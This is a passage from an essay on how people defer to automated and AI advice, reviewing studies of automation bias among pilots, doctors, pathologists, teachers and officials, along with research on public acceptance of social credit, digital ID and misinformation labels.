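All of this assumes that the caseworker's own judgement adds something. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that for many questions it does not. He held that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it, even if she could not follow those reasons herself. On his view, it is sometimes rational not to think a question through for oneself, because someone who insisted on judging everything on her own would end up with cruder and less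 reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

According to Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig starts from the claim that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. He could imagine gathering evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, for him to do so for most. Almassi accepts that experts and others depend on one another in this way, but rejects the claim that the person who defers has no evidence. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, likewise tries to explain how a belief held on trust can be justified and amount to knowledge.

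The disagreement matters for anyone who relies on a machine. If deference is blind, a caseworker who defers to well-tested software is in the same position as one who defers to untested software. If a good track record counts as evidence, only the first is justified. The second view is more convincing, because she can learn from the record how often she will be wrong if she defers, even though she can't learn from it why the software reached a particular result.

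Hardwig was writing about human experts, who have reasons for what they believe. For software, measured accuracy has to take the place of those reasons, and the argument applies only if three conditions are met. The software must be more accurate than she would be on cases of the same kind. She must have grounds for believing this, such as a recent test by someone other than the supplier. The software must also be accurate about the particular question she has to answer, because deference should be specific, as trust should be in Lee and See's account.

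Where these conditions hold, deferring can produce better decisions than judging for oneself. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the caseworker, working alone, is right in 85. If she replaces its answer with her own whenever they disagree, she will be right in 85 cases, and ten fewer people will get a correct decision than if she had deferred.

Instead of always copying the software or ignoring it, she can check the cases in which she might have something to add. She can accept the software's answer unless she finds something specific that it could not have taken into account, such as a letter from a landlord that nobody had entered in the system. If she finds four of the software's five errors this way and leaves its correct answers alone, 99 decisions in 100 will be right.

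Someone also has to keep collecting evidence about whether the software is reliable. A patient can defer to her doctor because other doctors, researchers and regulators examine what doctors do. If every caseworker defers to the software, assuming her colleagues are checking it, nobody has up-to-date grounds for trusting it, and Hardwig's argument no longer justifies their deference.

How much the caseworker should check also depends on her role. A claimant who accepts the calculated amount without redoing the sum is like Hardwig's layperson, and nobody is relying on the claimant to catch mistakes. The office employs the caseworker partly to catch them. If she defers to the software every time, her signature adds no independent opinion to the file, even though her decisions may be as accurate as the software's.

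## Automation bias: missing and following the machine's errors

A caseworker who always accepts the software's answer makes all of its mistakes, which are of two kinds. She makes an omission error if the software fails to flag a claim that someone has submitted twice and she pays it, although both copies are in the file. She makes a commission error if the software flags a sound claim and she stops the payment, although a letter in the file explains the discrepancy. In Meyer's terms, omission errors come from relying on the machine when it gives no alert, and commission errors come from complying with its alerts.

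Automation bias covers both missing the machine's errors and following them, but only when the person had information available that could have revealed the error. If the file held no letter to alert the caseworker, she was unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that information doesn't count as available if finding it would have been unreasonably burdensome, for instance because her workload left no time to look.

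### Errors in a simulated cockpit

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in a set of studies for NASA. In the first, reported in *Automation*, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

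Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down their average scores, with some entries worked out from the other averages.

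| Type of event | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. The aid therefore helped overall unless a mistake on the events it got wrong did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the others. The simulation treated all events alike, but in a real cockpit the events an aid gets wrong may also be the most dangerous.

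The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving directives, but the students put the figure at about 81 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong directives, so too much trust in the aid does not explain these errors.

Differences in trust between students may still have mattered. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Her text describes the opposite pattern, but this seems to be a slip. The correlation in the table is also hard to interpret because the students gave their estimates after the flights. A student who had caught several of the aid's mistakes would report that it made more of them, so catching errors may have lowered trust, rather than low trust helping students catch errors.

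Students also made more errors if they felt the aid had let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. People can hand over a task because it is dull, even if they don't think the machine is especially good at it.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A caseworker may wrongly confirm a flag because she never opened the file, or because she read the letter but trusted the software more. Skitka calls the second error, giving the evidence too little weight, "discounting". The flight experiment could not distinguish the two errors because it did not record whether the students had looked at the gauges before following the aid.

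The study's results also have another possible explanation. The aid always told the students to act, while the gauges usually indicated that they should do nothing or do something else. Some students may have followed wrong directives because they preferred acting to waiting.

Skitka tested these explanations by giving people both sources of information together. She based the first scenario on an earlier simulation of an engine fire, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of these pilots did so, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

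In Skitka's version, 70 students imagined they were flying an aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges showed the second was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were and whether the nearest airport was close or far. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Since she varied the reliability of both in the same way, a group with no preference for either would average zero.

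The average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. In similar scenarios, 69 other students averaged −0.01 for a car with engine trouble, and another 61 averaged 0.04 for an overheating nuclear reactor.

The reactor scenario also showed how much people prefer to act. For half the students, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. The students leaned towards shutting the reactor down in both cases, especially when a mistake could release radioactivity. Some of the commission errors in the flight experiment may therefore have had little to do with the advice coming from a machine.

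Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look, and that they weigh what they do see fairly. The scenarios support this only in part. An average near zero can hide opposite preferences, and in the engine scenario the students' scores clustered on either side of zero. The students also had no other tasks and could read the reliability of each source off the page, which operators can rarely do. Most importantly, the students were weighing the computer against other instruments, whereas a caseworker has to weigh the software against her own reading of a letter, which she may doubt more than she would doubt a gauge.

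### Evidence for each mechanism

Other experiments suggest that both mechanisms occur. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent, compared with having no software. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

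An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, is better evidence of discounting. Participants saw a record of another player's past choices, judged what that player would do next, and then decided whether to cooperate. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert made no significant difference. These participants had already looked at the evidence and judged the other player unlikely to cooperate, so a failure to look cannot explain why they cooperated anyway.

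Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to check the machine's output, from strong automation bias, in which they check it but defer anyway. They treat weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as a misplaced transfer of authority to the machine. It can be hard to tell which has occurred. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the operators had already seen that some of their displays were wrong, which suggests strong bias. But Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice favoured the automated settings, so the crews may have been doing what the organisation expected.

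### Is it a bias?

The word "bias" suggests that people favour the machine when they weigh the evidence. People who never look at the evidence aren't weighing it, so we should judge them, as with complacency, by whether checking was worth the time and effort.

The students in the flight experiment probably checked the gauges too little. They had a reason to neglect them, since the moving target needed constant attention. But students with the aid did not follow the target significantly better than those without it, so checking the gauges less brought no measurable benefit.

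Discounting is closer to what people usually mean by bias, but it can be reasonable too. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that it is rational for someone unsure of her own judgement to defer to a machine with a good record. They reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the machine can do, not on how confident its user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows the scoring software has data on few such applicants, but he accepts its "high risk" label because it has usually been right.

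The loan officer is biased because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the software in this case. The example does not show that people are biased whenever they are unsure, defer to a more accurate machine and turn out to be wrong.

Many researchers nevertheless treat too much trust as the main cause of automation bias, including Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies for *AI & Society* in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites their review for the finding that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it themselves. Verifying an output means looking at the evidence, so this finding is at least as consistent with people failing to look as with people trusting too much.

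### Doctors given wrong advice

Recent experiments with professionals show large effects, though some are less clear than their headlines suggest. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the most direct, a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received correct recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

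Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent. These figures cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the share of correct diagnoses in them was about 29 percentage points lower.

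The trial shows that doctors do better with right advice than with wrong advice, but it had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the doctors with flawed advice may have done worse partly because they lacked this help in three of the cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors, in which those who also saw ratings of the advice's accuracy scored higher.

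Dratsch and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect advice in an experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
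|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may have been so large partly because the first ten suggestions were correct, which made it reasonable to trust the product for a while.

Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly increased the chance of a right decision, but wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice. The experiment with medical students who prescribed drugs supports the same conclusion.

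### Pathologists and the pull of a number

In many jobs, advice comes as a number, and a person can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice,

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first thinks that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60 per cent and she settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

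In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have been shown.

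But giving advice about half the weight can be reasonable. If an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes different errors, the average of your two estimates will usually be better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats 0.5 as a generally rational weight for independent, well-meant advice, and other research in which people gave advice a weight of only about 0.3. By that standard, people more often give advice too little weight than too much. The pathologists' overall performance also improved with the AI.

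Jovchevski and colleagues recount that the experts made 560 estimates with the AI and in 67 of them adopted its recommendation over their own earlier assessment. The switch improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Dividing 38 by 560 gives the automation bias rate of 7 per cent that Rosbach and colleagues report. However, an expert can make this error only when her first assessment was right and the AI is wrong. Many of the 560 estimates did not meet both conditions, so the rate among those that did must be higher.

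However, some of the 38 may not have been due to the AI. The experts had made their first estimates at least two weeks earlier, and people who judge the same image twice often give different answers. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many correct assessments turn into wrong ones anyway. The delay also weakens the claim by Jovchevski and colleagues that these are cases of strong automation bias, because an expert who no longer remembered her first estimate was not knowingly overruling it.

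Half the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Teachers and harsh marks

These experiments mostly compare different advice from a machine, so they can't show whether people would resist the same bad advice from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher reviewed a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with the mark labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system.

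A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so 5 was too harsh and the fair mark was 8. Others saw only one, so 5 was too lenient and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points out.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent before adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.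 The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a joint analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

Most of the error had nothing to do with AI, so it would be wrong to call all of it automation bias. Teachers' corrections fell well short of the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label added only a few tenths of a point to the error. Errors were larger for lenient marks under both labels, perhaps because teachers were reluctant to lower a student's mark from 5 to 2.

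It is also unclear why the label mattered more for harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper attributes most of the effect to this. But it also reports that on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. They gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

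The AI label had the clearest effect on harsh marks among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, so they are weak evidence that enthusiasm for technology makes people worse at catching its errors, though they are better evidence that it does not help.

### Aversion and appreciation

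People also tend to avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the research. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) named this algorithm aversion.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In their experiments, people without special expertise gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

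The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons and different experience with the machine. Someone may prefer a machine's judgement to a stranger's but her own to both, and she may reject the machine after seeing it fail. An experiment that tests only whether people "trust algorithms" can produce either result, depending on the alternative.

Doctors also gain surprisingly little from good advice in some trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases, with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors who had the model may have shown algorithm aversion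 by rejecting its good answers, or they may just have asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both tendencies in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft, for seven or ten seconds apiece, and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst after answering and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right or wrong.

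The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn think people with the least background are averse to AI, those with a little knowledge are overconfident, and those with the most are better at judging when to rely on it.

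The rise and fall are real differences in how often people changed their answers, but changing an answer isn't always automation bias. The measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a person who changed her answer less often may have rejected good advice. The fall at the upper end also depends on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, while the highest scores were close to 0.9.

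It is hard to say how often participants should have switched their answers. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it was worthless, and anyone who knew this would have ignored it. But the participants didn't know this, and they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, hardly better than guessing. Someone who does that poorly and hears that an adviser has been extensively tested should probably accept its answer whenever they disagree.

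People changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. The advice would have contradicted them in about half of those rounds, so they probably accepted it in a little under half of the disagreements. They relied on it more than its quality justified, though less than would have made sense given what many of them had been told about it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

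Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the public, but the original difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. However, the cadets also took part three years after the public, when people had more experience of AI, and they had volunteered for a study run through one of their courses.

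The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful because the analysis, which is meant to cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with it. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine). If rounds with agreement were included, someone who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

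### When people defer and when they refuse

The experiments agree most closely that skilled and self-confident people rely less on AI. In the aircraft task, people who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI. Relying less is sensible for people who are good at the task, but it becomes aversion if the machine is better than they are, as it was for Logg and colleagues' forecasters.

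Experience does not protect people from every kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an early study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Expertise helps people recognise bad advice, but it may not make them look for problems that trigger no alarm.

People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They have less to compare the machine's answer with, and each check takes longer. The number of other tasks they have also matters, though people with a single task make these errors too, particularly in medicine.

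A machine's record can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies, as in the gauge-monitoring experiment of 1993. But a visible mistake can lead people to reject a good system. Explaining the mistake can restore their trust, sometimes when it isn't warranted. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people trusted an aid more after learning why it might err, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

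General attitudes to AI affect how people respond to information about a particular system. In the aircraft task, people who trusted AI more than average followed a well-tested system noticeably more often than an untested one. The description of a system's testing made little difference to people who trusted AI less. Someone who distrusts AI in general may therefore reject a good system, just as an enthusiast may accept a bad one, because neither has paid much attention to how well it works.

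Time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues cite other experiments in which it reduced reliance on automation. A person in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or ignore it because reading it takes time. The choice probably depends on whether the advice arrives before or after the person has made up their mind.

The same caseworker could show both tendencies. She may overrule the software on claims she knows well, even when it is right, and accept its answer on claims whose complicated records she can hardly check, even when it is wrong. She would then defer most on the claims where she is least able to catch an error.

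## Citizens and officials: bias, cost or lack of choice

A claimant never sees the score and so can do even less than a caseworker to catch an error. Yet the experiments on complacency and automation bias mostly tested people who work with a machine's output, rather than the people being assessed. *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, treats citizens' responses to algorithms as a separate research theme.

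To apply the findings about operators to citizens, we would need three premises:

1. Citizens accept automated trust systems.
2. Their acceptance grows as they are exposed to the systems.
3. The growth is cognitive, meaning that it comes from something like habituation or automation bias.

People also go along with a system because refusing is expensive or impossible, so acceptance could be common, and growing, without any bias.

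### What approval of social credit measures

China's social credit systems are commercial and government schemes that rate people and firms on conduct such as repaying debts. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people in China about them in 2018. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, 80 per cent approved somewhat or strongly. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, reports that 1 per cent disapproved.

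Respondents may have been afraid to criticise a government project. The researchers did not think so, because people gave similar answers in in-depth interviews. But someone who is careful on an online form has at least as much reason to be careful with an interviewer. A list experiment would be a better check. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus "I oppose the social credit system". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages would give an estimate of how many people oppose the system without exposing any of them.

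Even people who sincerely approve of social credit may not be content to be watched. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* reports that three-quarters of respondents thought Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit would be a good way to tackle it. Most also believed that the intelligence services could access their data anyway, so they may have seen little privacy left to lose by approving.

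Approval also depends on what people have heard. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 students in three regions. Students who learned how the state could use the social credit system for repression supported it less. Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* adds that only 2.8 per cent of 650 state media reports included anything negative about the system. This suggests that some support comes from a lack of information rather than from habituation.

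People's interests also affect whether they support social credit systems. Stanford SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises research by Chuncheng Liu in which wealthy, educated and urban people were especially supportive, while Communist Party members were less so. Liu suggests that the urban upper classes see the systems as reinforcing rules that already favour them. People with middling ties to the party-state may resent the extra scrutiny but lack the power to avoid it.

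The survey therefore supports the claim that many people in China approve of social credit as they understand it, but not the claim that they would choose to be scored if they could refuse without losing anything.

### Does acceptance grow with exposure?

A single survey can't show whether approval has grown, but Kostka's gives some reason to doubt that contact with government scoring produced the approval. Of her respondents, 43 per cent lived in a place with a government pilot. Only 11 per cent of these knew they were part of one, so the rest can hardly have got used to it.

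Commercial schemes are a more likely source of familiarity, since over 80 per cent of respondents used one. But the most popular, Sesame Credit, gave people with good scores benefits such as deposit-free rentals. A person who likes the scheme after a year of waived deposits may like it because it is useful rather than because it is familiar.

Comparisons between countries don't establish why people accept these systems either. In a survey on facial recognition published in 2021, Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel found the highest acceptance in China and the lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. These countries differ in how often people encounter the technology, but also in their laws, history and the risks of speaking freely.

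Support can also fall as a system comes closer to being introduced. In June 2025, the polling organisation More in Common found that 53 per cent of people in Britain favoured a national digital identity card. After the government announced in September that workers would need a digital identity, support fell to 31 per cent. Few people had used the scheme by then, so they were reacting to the plan and to the politicians behind it. The fall still shows that people may stop supporting an idea once they learn that they cannot refuse it.

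People's behaviour can change even if their attitudes stay the same. Suppose an airport has both face-scanning gates and staffed desks. Some travellers don't mind being scanned, some would queue for up to 20 extra minutes to avoid it, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If the queue for the desks is 8 minutes longer than the queue for the gates, 40 per cent of travellers will use the gates. If the airport closes some desks and the difference rises to 16 minutes, 80 per cent will use the gates, even though they like being scanned no more than before.

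Reopening the desks would help separate the explanations. If gate use soon fell back to 40 per cent, the queue had caused the increase. If it stayed near 80 per cent, travellers might have formed a habit or learned that the gates did them no harm.

### Acceptance without approval

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, offer the main rival to explanations based on bias. They define digital resignation as wanting to control the information companies hold about you but feeling unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

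In a 2015 American survey, Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper measured resignation to tracking. They counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. They found that 58 per cent of respondents met both conditions. Judged only by their clicks, most of these people would have appeared to accept tracking.

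Resignation makes different predictions from approval, habit and cost, particularly about what happens when refusing becomes easy and effective.

| Why she goes along | Her view when asked | When refusing becomes easy and effective |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | She is in favour | She keeps accepting |
| Habit | She may object or have no view | She keeps accepting for a while |
| Cost | She objects, but not enough to pay the price | She refuses |
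| Resignation | She objects and thinks refusing is useless | She refuses once she believes it will work |

Apple ran something like this test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. People could already limit tracking, but they had to find the option in their phone's settings. Estimates of how many people agreed varied widely but were generally below half. Many people who had gone along with tracking evidently did not want it. The word "track" in the request may have put some people off, and the result doesn't show whether people had gone along with tracking because they were resigned to it or because the setting took effort to find.

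Resignation can be rational and still rest on a mistaken belief. It makes sense not to spend an evening on privacy settings that change nothing, but someone who never tries them will not find out whether they work. Resignation is also hard for the institution to see. If a thousand claimants each decide that an appeal is pointless, the benefits office receives no appeals and may conclude that its decisions are sound. If the office saves money when people give up, it has little reason to correct the claimants' belief or its own.

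### What people infer when there is no label

Some findings about citizens do involve a change in belief. When a platform labels some news stories as false, readers may take the lack of a label as a sign that a story is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants gave the tagged headlines an average rating of 0.187 and the untagged false headlines 0.229. A group that saw no tags gave the false headlines 0.220. The rise from 0.220 to 0.229 was small, but participants may not have noticed or understood the tag.

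The second experiment used a bright red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps used | Would share, "FALSE" stamps used |
|---|---|---|
| False and stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False but unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True and unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps did more good than harm here because three-quarters of the false headlines had one. The share of all false headlines that people would pass on fell from 29.8 to about 21 per cent. If both effects stayed the same size, though, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall.

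The inference from a missing stamp is an example of reliance on silence, and it can be correct. Let *t* be the chance that a headline is true before the reader looks for a stamp, and *k* the share of false headlines that get one. If true headlines never get a stamp, the chance that an unstamped headline is true is

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *k*)).

When half of all headlines are true and three-quarters of the false ones are stamped, an unstamped headline has an 80 per cent chance of being true (0.5 / 0.625). Participants in the second experiment knew that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines, so they had good reason to trust the unstamped ones more. On a platform that stamps only 2 per cent of false headlines, the chance is 50.5 per cent, and a reader would be wrong to trust a headline much more because it has no stamp.

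Pennycook and colleagues developed a more general model of this kind, which predicts that the effect will disappear if headlines that pass a check are labelled too. In the second experiment, another group saw "TRUE" stamps as well, and they were less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. The effect therefore seems to come from how people interpret a missing stamp, and clearer labelling can correct it.

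A later study tested labels that don't assess truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States news posts with true or false claims, illustrated by human-made or AI-generated images. When the AI images carried an "AI-Generated" label, people were better at rejecting the false claims they illustrated. But people believed fewer true claims with those images, and were more likely to accept false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false.

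The labels described how an image was made, so this does not replicate the work by Pennycook and colleagues. It is closer to an error, however, because AI images in the experiment accompanied true and false claims alike, so a label was no evidence of whether a claim was true. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment a realistic AI image may well be a reason for doubt. A missing label is much weaker evidence, because false claims often come with genuine photographs.

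*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect on unlabelled posts. In its experiment, 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain saw nine Facebook posts about COVID-19. Some also saw comments from other users correcting four of the six false posts. The comments did not significantly change how accurate people thought the uncorrected posts were. This is unsurprising, because people don't expect other users to check every post, so the lack of a comment implies little. The corrections also had small effects on the posts they corrected, and the experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one in the first headline experiment.

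Labels can also affect people who distrust the issuer. In research by Cameron Martel and David Rand, reported by MIT Sloan, warnings reduced belief in false headlines even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least. As with operators, citizens' stated distrust is a poor guide to whether they will act on a signal.

### Officials who follow the advice they expect

Officials have more room to disagree with a machine than citizens do, so automation bias is a more plausible explanation of their behaviour. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. They asked people to make decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

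In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's predictions than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

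The experiments test automation bias only narrowly because they compare deference to a machine with deference to an expert. If people follow both too readily, there will be no difference between the two, just as the Greek teachers corrected too little even when they thought a colleague had given the mark. The results count against a special deference to machines, but they don't show that people weighed the conflicting evidence well.

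In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time no selective adherence either. They had run it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of fraud. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, and the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

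Selective adherence is easy to miss in an office's totals. Suppose the software flags 100 claims from a minority group and 100 from everyone else, and is right about 80 in each group. A caseworker confirms every flag on the minority group's claims but rejects 10 of the 20 wrong flags on the other claims. She confirms 190 of the 200 flags, so she appears to defer to the software equally for both groups. Yet 20 people in the minority group wrongly lose their payments, compared with 10 in the other group.

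### A category that officials rarely changed

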